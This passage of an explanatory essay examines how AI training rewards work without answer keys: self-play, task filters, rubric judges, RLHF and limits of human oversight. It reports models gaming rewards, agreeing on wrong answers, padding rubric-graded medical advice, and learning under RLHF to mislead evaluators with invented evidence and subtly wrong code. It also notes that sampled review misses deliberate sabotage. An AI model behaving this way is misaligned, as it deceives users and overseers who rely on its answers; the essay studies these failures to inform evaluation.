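Python also checks the solver's answers. If the solver succeeds at rate s, the proposer's reward is 1 − s, except that it is 0 if the solver always or never succeeds. This favors tasks that are harder for the solver than the evenly matched games of AlphaZero's self-play are for its players. A task the solver solves once in eight attempts earns the proposer 0.875, while one it solves half the time earns 0.5.

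A 7-billion-parameter Qwen programming model trained without any human-written tasks improved from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests and from 56.6% to 61.6% on programming tests. Its combined average was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Larger models gained more. Earlier experiments showed that Qwen models can gain on mathematics tests for reasons unrelated to the reward, so the result for a Llama model may be a better guide. The Llama model gained 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from ordinary training on human-written problems.

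*R-Zero* (2025) uses neither Python nor any other outside check. One copy of the model, the challenger, is rewarded most when the answers of another copy, the solver, are about evenly divided. The solver trains on its own majority votes. The paper reports a gain of 6.49 points on mathematics after three rounds for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. But when Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) ran the method themselves for *J-Zero*, performance peaked after two rounds and then declined.

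A problem that the model solves half the time is ideal for learning if a reliable verifier checks the answers. When the labels come from majority voting, however, the vote is least trustworthy on problems that divide the model's answers. The solver's labels are therefore likely to get worse as the challenger gets better at writing such problems.

Other systems give mixed evidence on how long such gains last. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which studies agents that teach themselves to search for information, reports large gains in the first round, but results after the second round varied with model size. *MM-Zero* (2026) reports that a model for images and text was still improving after five rounds. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes a compromise in which the challenger sees a few human-written examples and the solver trains on medium-difficulty problems drawn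 from both the human-written examples and the challenger's output.

### The filter on generated tasks

Researchers have mostly tried to stabilize these systems by improving the reward. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) traces the instability to the filter that decides which generated tasks the model trains on. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the output of programs. The filter admitted a program only if it ran without errors and gave the same output twice. The team repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial language in which every valid expression evaluates to exactly one whole number. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

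| What the solver's reward measured | Filter | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the true output | On | 71% | 61% |
| Match with the true output | Off | Under 1% | 50% to 58% |
| Agreement among the solver's answers | On | 67% | 60% to 63% |
| Agreement among the solver's answers | Off | Under 1% | 18% to 38% |
| Untrained model | | 14% | 53% |

With the filter on, a solver that never saw true outputs did almost as well as one that did. Without the filter, training on Python programs destroyed the model's ability under either reward. Solvers rewarded for agreement learned within about 200 steps to agree on wrong answers. Those rewarded for matching true outputs failed because the task pool filled up with programs whose output depended on chance or on details of the system. In the artificial language, which doesn't allow such programs, the true-output reward caused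 neither collapse nor clear improvement.

Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more than the reward. Their filter runs the code, so it is itself an outside check. The experiment shows that outside information can be enough even if it enters only through the choice of tasks, but it does not show that a model can do without that information.

With the filter off, a solver trained on agreement among its own answers collapsed faster when the proposer had access to the true outputs. Pu and colleagues suggest that such a proposer writes cleaner tasks, on which the solver's answers agree more easily. An outside check on the proposer therefore doesn't protect the solver.

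They also let a fraction of the invalid programs through the filter. At 5%, the gap between the solver's agreement reward and its true accuracy on the training tasks grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy hardly changed. As the fraction rose from 20% to 40%, test accuracy fell from 65.1% to 0.4%. At 40%, a broader average over several tests still looked normal, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

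The filter's J was still 0.6 at that point. Pu and colleagues contrast this with the threshold of zero that Rad and colleagues derived, but the filter's J measures how well it separates valid tasks from invalid ones, not right answers from wrong ones. Rad and colleagues also assume a fixed set of problems, whereas in Pu and colleagues' setup, bad tasks influence which tasks the model proposes next.

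A strict filter prevents collapse but doesn't guarantee continued progress. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposed tasks were suitable, and learning stopped after about 440 steps. AlphaZero doesn't need anyone to invent new problems, because a stronger opponent creates them by playing better moves.

### What a closed loop can add

Self-play can still improve a system through computation alone, without outside information. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but working it out takes far too much calculation. AlphaZero's search does a little of this calculation, and training stores the result in the network. A language model can do something similar if it can improve on its first attempt, for example by voting among several answers, dividing the problem into parts or checking its work. Training can then teach it to do as well in one attempt.

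Checking helps most when it is easier than solving. In a test of this by He and colleagues, a model combined given numbers to reach a target, then judged whether its own solution was correct. Using these judgments as the reward worked much better than using an entropy reward. Around step 200 the self-assigned rewards became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own checks, but they later recovered. An instruction-tuned Qwen model improved from about 60% to over 80%. The corresponding base model succeeded with only one of two wordings of the self-checking prompt, so the method depends on how well the model can already judge.

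Chu and colleagues used problem division to train a judge along with the solver. The judge learned to prefer answers that the model had assembled from solved parts over its one-shot answers. This misled the judge at first, because the assembled answers were better in only 21% of first-round cases, according to Claude Opus 4.8, which the researchers used as an independent evaluator. From the fourth round the assembled answers were better more than half the time, and later 70% to 80% of the time. The judge also learned to prefer the solver's answers over the challenger's, and these comparisons provided better supervision early on.

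With this judge, the model improved for ten rounds and gained 9.5 points on tests with checkable answers, compared with 7.8 points with a frozen judge. The judge started as a ready-made reward model, so most of this gain relied on outside information already built into it. The ten rounds also gave the solver only 150 training steps, while the most stable majority-vote run lasted 1,000, so we can't yet tell whether retraining the judge prevents collapse or only postpones it.

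A closed loop cannot supply facts that the model lacks. For example, voting among the model's own answers won't reveal the melting point of an alloy that nobody has measured. Self-grading can correct a mistake only if another of the model's abilities, such as checking or combining easier steps, favors the right answer.

An outside check can help without containing more knowledge than the model. A Python interpreter has no facts about mathematics or the world that a language model could copy, but it runs code by the same rules whatever the model predicts, so the model can't improve its score by becoming more confident in a mistake.

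## Rewards for work that has no answer key

For most paid work, such as writing a legal opinion or a marketing plan, no program can check whether the result is any good. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a "verifier's law", which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI on it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The table shows how his five conditions apply to three kinds of work.

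| Wei's condition | Proof in a formal language | Essay | Business plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| People agree on what a good solution is | Yes | Only in part | Largely, if the aim is profit |
| Checking takes seconds | Usually | No, if it includes the facts | No, it takes years |
| A checker can handle many solutions at once | Yes | Only if a model does the reading | No |
| The verdict closely tracks quality | Yes | Readers differ | Luck and rivals interfere |
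| The score ranks solutions | No, a proof passes or fails | Roughly | Yes, by money earned |

Wei points out that an essay can take longer to fact-check than to write. People can make some tasks easier to verify by doing work in advance. An expert has to check a proof written in ordinary prose, but once someone has stated the theorem in a formal language, a program can check any number of attempts to prove it. Answer keys and unit tests make other problems easier to check. This preparation helps little with a business plan, because nobody knows yet how the market will respond.

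The law is hard to test. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most popular benchmarks, and nearly all of these are easy to verify. But he also says that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular, so popular benchmarks include few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. His conditions also leave out what Patel calls grindability. Andrej Karpathy's version, which Willison (2025) quotes, includes it by requiring that a model be able to restart the task and make many attempts, as well as get a reward.

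### Human approval as the reward

The most established substitute for an answer key is human preference. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model against a reward model that predicts people's choices. The reward can be wrong because the reward model mispredicts what people prefer, which over-optimization makes worse, or because people prefer the worse answer.

People's choices are also less firm than the recorded labels suggest. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 annotators chose between pairs of AI responses. Four times each, they were shown the response they had rejected on the next page, as if they had chosen it, and asked to justify it. They often didn't notice, and even those who described the swap in a questionnaire afterward had missed most of their own. Real labeling platforms don't swap answers, so the result isn't an error rate for preference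 data, but it suggests that many choices rest on slight differences.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and people had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and people had ten minutes to judge it. After RLHF, the share of answers that people judged correct rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the story questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs, but the share that were actually correct hardly changed. On the story questions, with one of the reward models, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

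The evaluators said the trained model cherry-picked evidence from the story or invented it. On the programming task, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people typically checked a program with two or three simple tests. The model learned to write programs that were harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests but were partly wrong.

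In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found a simpler reason for the results on the story questions. The program cut each story to 482 tokens, which left too little information to answer about 87% of the questions. The reward model received none of the story, so it could only score how plausible an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues gave the full stories to both the reward model and the model being trained, and switched to a newer Llama model that reasoned step by step, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

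When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, and the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not recur. The original effect therefore depended on the model or the prompting as well as on the missing text. They tested only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They still accept that training on approval can teach a model to mislead people, and they note that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' reactions.

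The original experiment is still informative about a narrower case, where neither the model nor the verifier has the information that makes an answer true. The reward then cannot favor true answers, and the model can increase the reward only by sounding right. In a reading test, a developer can fix this by supplying the story. Clients who ask for advice they cannot check are in much the same position as that reward model, but there may be no equivalent text to give them.

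### Judges, reference answers and rubrics

Human labels are slow to collect, so developers often use a language model as the judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) breaks its score into three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

The noise is random error, and the bias is systematic error, such as a preference for long or flattering answers.

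The information given to the judge makes a large difference. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,500 medical conversations, with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge that assigned rewards. They tested the trained model on 1,000 other conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with grading criteria written by physicians.

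| What the judge had besides the question and the answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

To make a rubric, a stronger model turns the reference answer into 7 to 20 yes-or-no criteria and labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The judge can check the criteria one by one. With cⱼ = 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if not, and wⱼ for the criterion's weight, the reward is

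r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. Alternatively, the judge reads the whole list and gives a single mark from 1 to 10. The single mark worked slightly better overall, and the rubric scores in the table come from this method.

Rubrics written without a reference answer did no better than the reference answer alone, so the gain over a plain judge seems to come as much from the information in the reference as from the checklist format. GPT-4o-mini also graded the main tests, so part of the gain may reflect its biases. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because its multiple-choice science questions have an answer key. On that test, training with science rubrics beat training with a plain judge by up to 7% in relative terms.

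The concern about GPT-4o-mini was justified. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at Scale AI compared judges with a panel of three frontier models. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while a larger open model, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of both. The researchers then trained a model against each judge and examined the criteria that the judge newly marked as satisfied. In medicine, the share of these that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B.

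Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. They gave full credit to answers that met half of a two-part criterion, only implied what the criterion required, or covered the right topic without making the right claim. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that judges can also give high scores to responses that merely claim to be correct. It describes judges that gave full marks to every response to a prompt, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from.

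A better judge did not solve the problem, because the rubric was incomplete. After training with the larger judge in medicine, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness, but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. It is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than every way it could go wrong, and about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer.

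Another cause is the weighted sum, which can let optional criteria outweigh an essential one. Suppose a parent asks about a baby with a fever, and the rubric has one essential criterion, advice to get urgent care, and four optional ones, such as a reminder about fluids. With the weights above, the available points total 1.0 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. An answer that gives only the urgent advice scores 1.0/2.2, or 0.45, while one that omits it but meets all four optional criteria scores 1.2/2.2, or 0.55.

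*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a similar real case. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on medical rubrics was asked about a baby with a fever. It wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case, one of which required that the referral not be buried in text. Across HealthBench, training raised the model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score on physicians' criteria not used in training from 54.1 to 26.0.

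The researchers could see the problem before training by editing the untrained model's answers and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase could change it. Any developer with a rubric and a judge can run this test.

Grouping the criteria and giving credit for a group only if the answer met all of them helped, while shortening the trained model's answers by 42% did not. Suppose a group has three criteria that the model meets with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. If these are independent, an answer earns the group's credit 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 16% of the time. Raising the weakest probability by 0.1 adds 8 percentage points, while raising one of the others by 0.1 adds only 2. A weighted sum with equal weights would reward all three improvements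 equally.

Grouping alone recovered about a third of the loss. The full method also voids a group if the answer contains a serious mistake, such as delaying urgent care. It slightly improved the rubric score and raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

The results were better outside medicine. Two judges without rubrics almost always preferred the trained model's writing to the untrained model's, and they mostly preferred its dialogue too. On WritingBench, a writing test, the score rose from 49.2 to 64.6. But imitating example answers, without any reinforcement learning, raised it to 63.9, so rubric rewards may add little where good examples exist. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model 1% of the time and the other preferred it 90% of the time, so it is unclear whether the model's open-ended answers improved. The training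 does seem to have helped with multiple-choice questions, since the score on GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, rose from 41.1% to 44.7%.

### Trained verifiers and checkable games

A trained verifier can check answers against an answer key even when a correct answer can be worded in many ways. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier on questions from science, business, economics and history. The verifier compares the model's final answer with a reference and gives 1 for a match, 0 for a mismatch and −0.5 if it finds no final answer. A 4-billion-parameter model trained earlier with this verifier on 230,000 questions scored 50.0% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 43.4% for the base model. But a trained verifier can be easy to fool, as Huang and colleagues found in mathematics, and it still requires a reference answer short enough to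 match, so it can grade a question about the year of a treaty but not an essay on the treaty's causes.

A more inventive approach builds a game with a known answer around the open-ended task. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *走出数学与代码，大模型还能自我进化吗？* (2026), describes SpyRL, which works like a party game about finding an impostor:

1. The program gives several copies of a model the same document or writing prompt, but hides parts of it from one copy, the spy.
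2. Every copy writes a summary or story.
3. The copies read all the results and vote on who the spy is.
4. Copies earn a reward for voting correctly, and lose reward for their writing if others suspect them.

The program has a record of who the spy is, so it can grade the votes exactly. In a blind test of creative writing, ten doctoral students preferred the trained model's samples to the untrained model's 80% of the time on an early set of prompts and 85% of the time on a newer set. A 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven mathematics and general reasoning tests also rose by 9 points.

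Only the votes can be checked exactly, however. The reward for writing depends on the suspicions of other copies, so it is still a model's judgment, although the voting reward ties that judgment to a fact. The game also tests whether a text reveals that its writer was missing information, not whether the text is true, so a spy that fills the gap with a convincing invention may go unnoticed. Invention is welcome in a short story but would be a serious fault in a summary of a government report.

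### Does training on checkable work carry over?

Developers could also avoid grading open-ended work altogether. If training on mathematics and programming makes a model better at thinking in general, its essays and business plans might improve too. Yin and colleagues tested this by training copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with no earlier training in conversation, on 5,000 prompts each. They changed only the source of the prompts and the reward.

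| Prompts and reward | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, answer key | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects, trained verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
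| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

On Arena-Hard, training on mathematics with an answer key gave 71% of the gain from chat training, and on AlpacaEval it gave 45%. More checkable questions did not close the gap, since the model trained on 230,000 of them scored 65.0 and 30.3 on the two benchmarks, about the same as the one trained on 5,000 mathematics problems. This suggests that transfer from checkable tasks levels off early.

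These results call for some caution because a judge model graded the conversations and may share some of the reward model's preferences, though the gap remained after the researchers corrected for length and formatting. Part of the transfer may also come from a base model learning to give clear answers, which any training could teach. Chat training without an answer key raised mathematics scores as much as mathematics training did, a result similar to the Qwen model's improvement with coin-flip rewards. But the gains weren't just in format, since reasoning errors on MATH-500 fell from 26.6% to about 20%.

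Transfer also depends on the model. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, and on many tasks outside mathematics and programming, one improved while the other got worse. They explain this with a theory of training in which the model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. On a new problem, it keeps only the strategies that worked most often on similar training problems, and chooses among them as it did before training.

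Suppose the base model would use strategy A on a new problem 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and that only B and C work. If training favored A and B equally, the model stops using C and picks B with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5), so its chance of picking a working strategy falls from 50% to 37.5%. That chance would rise to 100% if training favored only B and fall to zero if it favored only A. Training on mathematics can therefore make a model better or worse at legal argument, depending on whether the strategies it favors also work there.

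Transfer varies even between subjects with checkable answers. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics improved puzzle solving but often made programming worse, whereas in the experiments by Yin and colleagues it improved programming by 24 points. Transfer is more consistent between similar tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that training Kimi K2.7 Code, a Chinese programming model, on 1,700 tasks raised its scores on six other programming benchmarks by 4.7 to 20.0 points. On one benchmark, whose projects take hours, much longer than any training task, the model completed 5 of 20, up from 1. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

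Developers can combine the two kinds of reward. In the experiments by Yin and colleagues, training on an equal mix of mathematics and chat prompts kept nearly all of the mathematics gain and most of the conversation gain. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, cites work in which a mix of verifiable and rubric rewards beat either one alone.

### Have less checkable skills stalled?

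In June 2026 Anthropic published evidence that AI was speeding up its own development. Its co-founder Jack Clark told Axios, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), that progress would accelerate in the coming years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that every capability the company can measure has followed the same curve, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. Toby Ord replied that month that AI improves less on tasks nobody can verify, and that its progress on them may level off at a lower point.

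Anthropic reports rapid gains. On the most open-ended programming tasks its staff gave to Claude, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 points in six months. Anthropic also tested Claude on 129 moments when a researcher had chosen a poor next step. Claude saw the work up to that point and proposed its own next step, which was better than the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because the test included only poor human choices, it doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, but the improvement between models is still informative.

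In both cases, however, another Claude model decided what counted as a success or a better step, and it may share the blind spots of the model it grades. Much open-ended programming is also partly checkable, because running the code can show whether a fix stops a crash. Anthropic says that large gaps remain in choosing which goals to pursue, the part of research that is hardest to grade.

Anthropic also reports that its staff correct Claude less and less often. This may mean that Claude's answers are becoming more accurate, but it would also fit Ord's account in an interview with Wiblin (2026). Ord argues that models produce answers users will find convincing and have become better at avoiding mistakes people can detect. Their answers may therefore be getting vaguer and harder to disprove instead of more accurate, though this is Ord's impression and not a measurement.

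Tests graded by people provide better evidence. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both its earlier Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Performance on such work has clearly not stalled near its 2025 level.

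This result does not settle Ord's prediction, which is about relative speed and the eventual ceiling. AI models took two years to go from low single digits to nearly full marks on SWE-bench, where automatic tests grade the work. The freelance scores cover only 13 months, so progress there doesn't look obviously slower. But the results so far could look the same even if the score were going to level off at 60%.

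FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. That can depend on whether the code is readable and fits the project, as well as whether it works. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. A single round of scores can't show a trend, and the figure isn't comparable with scores on older benchmarks that use only tests.

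Neither benchmark isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. The models of late 2026 differ from those of 2025 in their pretraining data, size, tools and computing per task, as well as in their rewards. Developers don't publish which rewards they used for which skills, so a better freelance score could come from rubric training, transfer from programming, or neither. Many freelance projects also have parts that a program could check, such as whether a file opens or a website loads. Wiblin, in another 2026 episode, lists the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest open questions in forecasting advanced AI. To measure what the rewards contribute, a developer would have to train copies of one large model with different rewards and have people grade their freelance work. Yin and colleagues did this on a small scale, using conversation instead of freelance work and a judge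 model instead of people.

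## Which capabilities can outrun human oversight, and which stall

A capability outruns human oversight if training keeps improving it after people can no longer judge the results. This requires a reward that doesn't depend on their judgment. If the reward does depend on it, or comes late and rarely, the capability is more likely to stall or to turn into skill at pleasing the judge. People can still grade freelance projects, because a client can tell whether an animation or a website is good enough, but that may change as models improve.

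| Kind of work | Training signal | What people can check |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Exact and immediate | The theorem's statement, but often not the argument |
| Large code changes | Good for whatever the tests cover | Samples of the code |
| Finding software flaws | Exact, since an attack works or fails | Each reported flaw, but not a claim that none remain |
| Persuasion | Noisy but plentiful | The facts in a message, but hardly its influence |
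| Long-range strategy | Late, rare and noisy | The outcome, years afterward |
| AI safety research | Good for some parts, missing for others | Results on known problems, but not on unknown ones |

Few people can judge formal proofs or large code changes, but both provide a good reward signal, so training on them can continue at full speed when human reviewers fall behind.

### Proofs without readers

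This has already happened in mathematics. A polytope is a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions. Its diameter is the number of edges on the shortest path between the two corners that are farthest apart. In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that the diameter never exceeds the number of faces minus the number of dimensions. A cube meets this limit exactly, with six faces, three dimensions and a diameter of three. Huiberts recounts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Francisco Santos Leal refuted the conjecture in 2010 with a polytope that exceeded the limit by 5%.

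That left the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which allows a much looser limit, such as a fixed power of the number of faces. It matters for the simplex method, a standard way to find the best plan under constraints, because the textbook version moves from corner to corner along the edges. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls an open online project he ran in 2010 that failed to settle the question.

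On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released an internal model's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The disproof is 57 pages long (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*). Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, accepted it. Huiberts, who studies the simplex method, wrote that she hadn't looked at the proof but believed it because of the Lean certificate. Nobody could confirm the result by building an example and counting edges. According to an AI that Huiberts consulted, the smallest polytope in the proof has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions.

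A Lean certificate "all but guarantees" that a proof is correct, Scientific American wrote in a report on another OpenAI proof, about the equations of fluid flow. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that people still have to check that the formal statement means what it should. For the Hirsch disproof, someone has to read the definitions of a polytope and its diameter and confirm that the theorem rules out every polynomial limit. This check would take no longer for a 5,000-page proof, so the verifier stays reliable however far the model gets ahead of its readers. Mathematicians can study the proof later to understand it, and Kalai mentions that another specialist, Jesús De Loera, is planning an online seminar on the new results.

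Mathematicians can check some AI results without a proof checker. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes a counterexample that fits into a single social media post. Mathematicians could verify it easily by calculating one determinant and confirming that the function sends different points to the same place. OpenAI had outside mathematicians check a disproof of a famous conjecture about distances between points in the plane, and they wrote a companion paper explaining the argument.

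Expert reading of this kind is hard to scale. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 188 papers that an internal OpenAI model had produced by early October. Some have no Lean version, so people still have to verify them, and OpenAI warns that some of those "could have issues".

### Answer keys that models overtake

An answer key is less reliable than a proof checker, because someone has to work out the answers first. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from researchers in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and tools for running code, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3.

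The model at first seemed to have failed several more problems. When the researchers consulted the experts who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, the model's answers all proved to be right.

If a developer had used the uncorrected key as a reward, training would have discouraged those right answers. This problem gets worse as models improve. Suppose 4% of the entries in a key are wrong. If a model is right half the time, about 4% of the answers the key rejects are correct. If the model is right 98% of the time, about 66% of the rejected answers are correct.

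When the model's answer differed from the answer key, the physicists could still determine which was right, because checking a solution is easier than finding one. But they looked for errors only in those cases, so they would have missed any mistake that the model and the key shared.

Chandra and colleagues also note that a physicist has to choose a question worth asking and, if it proves too hard, find an easier one that is still interesting, which the benchmark doesn't test. In their experience, current agents are poor at changing direction in this way, and when asked for new problems they dwell on details that people find dull. These are impressions, not measurements, but they fit the pattern, since there is no answer key for whether a question is interesting.

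### Code that nobody has time to read

Large programs are harder to oversee than proofs, because passing the automatic check doesn't establish that the program is sound. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes translating Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, into Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. A careful reviewer reading 300 lines an hour would need about 45 working weeks to read a new version of the same length.

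Code translation has an unusually good training signal, because developers can run the old and new programs on the same inputs and compare the results. New features have no old program to compare against, and a backdoor triggered by one particular input would pass almost any test suite.

Reviewers can instead read a random sample of the lines. If they read 2%, they will soon notice a bad habit that appears throughout the program, but they have only a 2% chance of seeing a flaw confined to a single line. Sampling therefore works reasonably well against sloppiness but poorly against deliberate sabotage.

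Finding software flaws has a clearer signal, because an attack either gives the attacker access or fails. A reviewer can confirm a reported flaw by running the attack on a copy of the program. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI judged that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Controlling who uses such a model and for what is harder than checking whether it has succeeded.

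### Do noisy domains have low skill ceilings?

Persuasion and long-range strategy have much noisier rewards. Some people argue that AI will never be far ahead of humans in such fields, because there is little skill to be had. The argument has four steps:

1. In chess and mathematics, a few people reliably beat everyone else. In politics and persuasion, nobody does.
2. The reason is noise. Results in these fields depend on many people whose reactions are unpredictable.
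3. Nobody can plan around what nobody can predict.
4. Extra intelligence therefore adds little, and even a very capable AI would be only slightly better than a skilled person.

Most famous politicians rose to power only once or twice, in one country and one period. Such short records would hide real skill, so they are weak evidence for the claim about human experts. Suppose a politician's talent gives her a 60% chance of winning elections that others would win half the time. In ten elections she would win six on average, but 38% of politicians without her talent would win at least six. A narrow spread among existing players also doesn't limit a new kind of player, as the ratings in backgammon and poker showed.

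In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman compare long-term planning to weather forecasting. Sophisticated weather models beat simple ones for the next few days, but their advantage shrinks for forecasts further ahead. Barak and Edelman expect the same in business and politics, and think a company run by an AI would have little advantage, if any, over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers.

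Barak and Edelman cite scores from Swedish army entrance tests, on which chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors scored about 1.2 above. They argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%. However, boards also choose leaders for experience, contacts and ambition, and all these scores lie within the human range.

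The weakest step in the argument is the one from "unpredictable" to "impossible to plan around." In pinball, for example, suppose each bounce off a round bumper multiplies any error in the ball's predicted position by five. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom grows to 2.4 centimeters, nearly the width of the ball. An initial error of a micrometer grows that large in between six and seven bounces, so measuring the ball's position ten thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by fewer than six bounces.

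But good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim for a ramp that brings it back, which keeps it away from the bumpers, so they don't need to predict 12 bounces. A player who could correct the ball's path after every second bounce would never let an error grow more than 25-fold. Companies do something similar when they sign a long contract instead of betting on next year's prices, as do politicians when they avoid unscripted debates. Superior intelligence could help an AI find predictable situations and react faster when something goes wrong. This argument fails when the outcome depends mostly on one decision that nobody can correct afterward, such as going to war.

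An AI also might not need to see far ahead. If a company makes 100 decisions a year and each adds 0.1% more value than a rival's, the company will be worth 2.7 times as much as the rival after ten years. But someone has to find out which decisions were 0.1% better, and ordinary business results are far too noisy to show that.

The argument is stronger as a claim about training. Barak and Edelman point out that long plans rarely earn a useful reward, as with other long tasks that one bad step can ruin. When they wrote, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games. It has since succeeded in programming, but a developer can restart a programming task, which isn't possible with a company. AI forecasters have matched skilled people only on questions that resolve within months. Long-range strategy is therefore the most likely of the six kinds of work to stall, mainly because feedback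 is so scarce. It remains unknown whether its skill ceiling is also low.

### Persuasion: tailored arguments and many listeners

Persuasion is better suited to training because a conversation takes minutes and millions of people can have one. An AI could also tailor its arguments to each listener, which no politician can do for a whole country.

A service that has millions of conversations a day can learn from feedback that would be too noisy for a single salesperson to learn from. Suppose that people's opinions after a conversation vary with a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, and that one way of arguing moves opinions one point further than another. Detecting this difference at two standard errors takes 5,000 conversations with each way of arguing. A service with ten million conversations a day would have all 10,000 in about a minute and a half.

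*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested what makes models persuasive in three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

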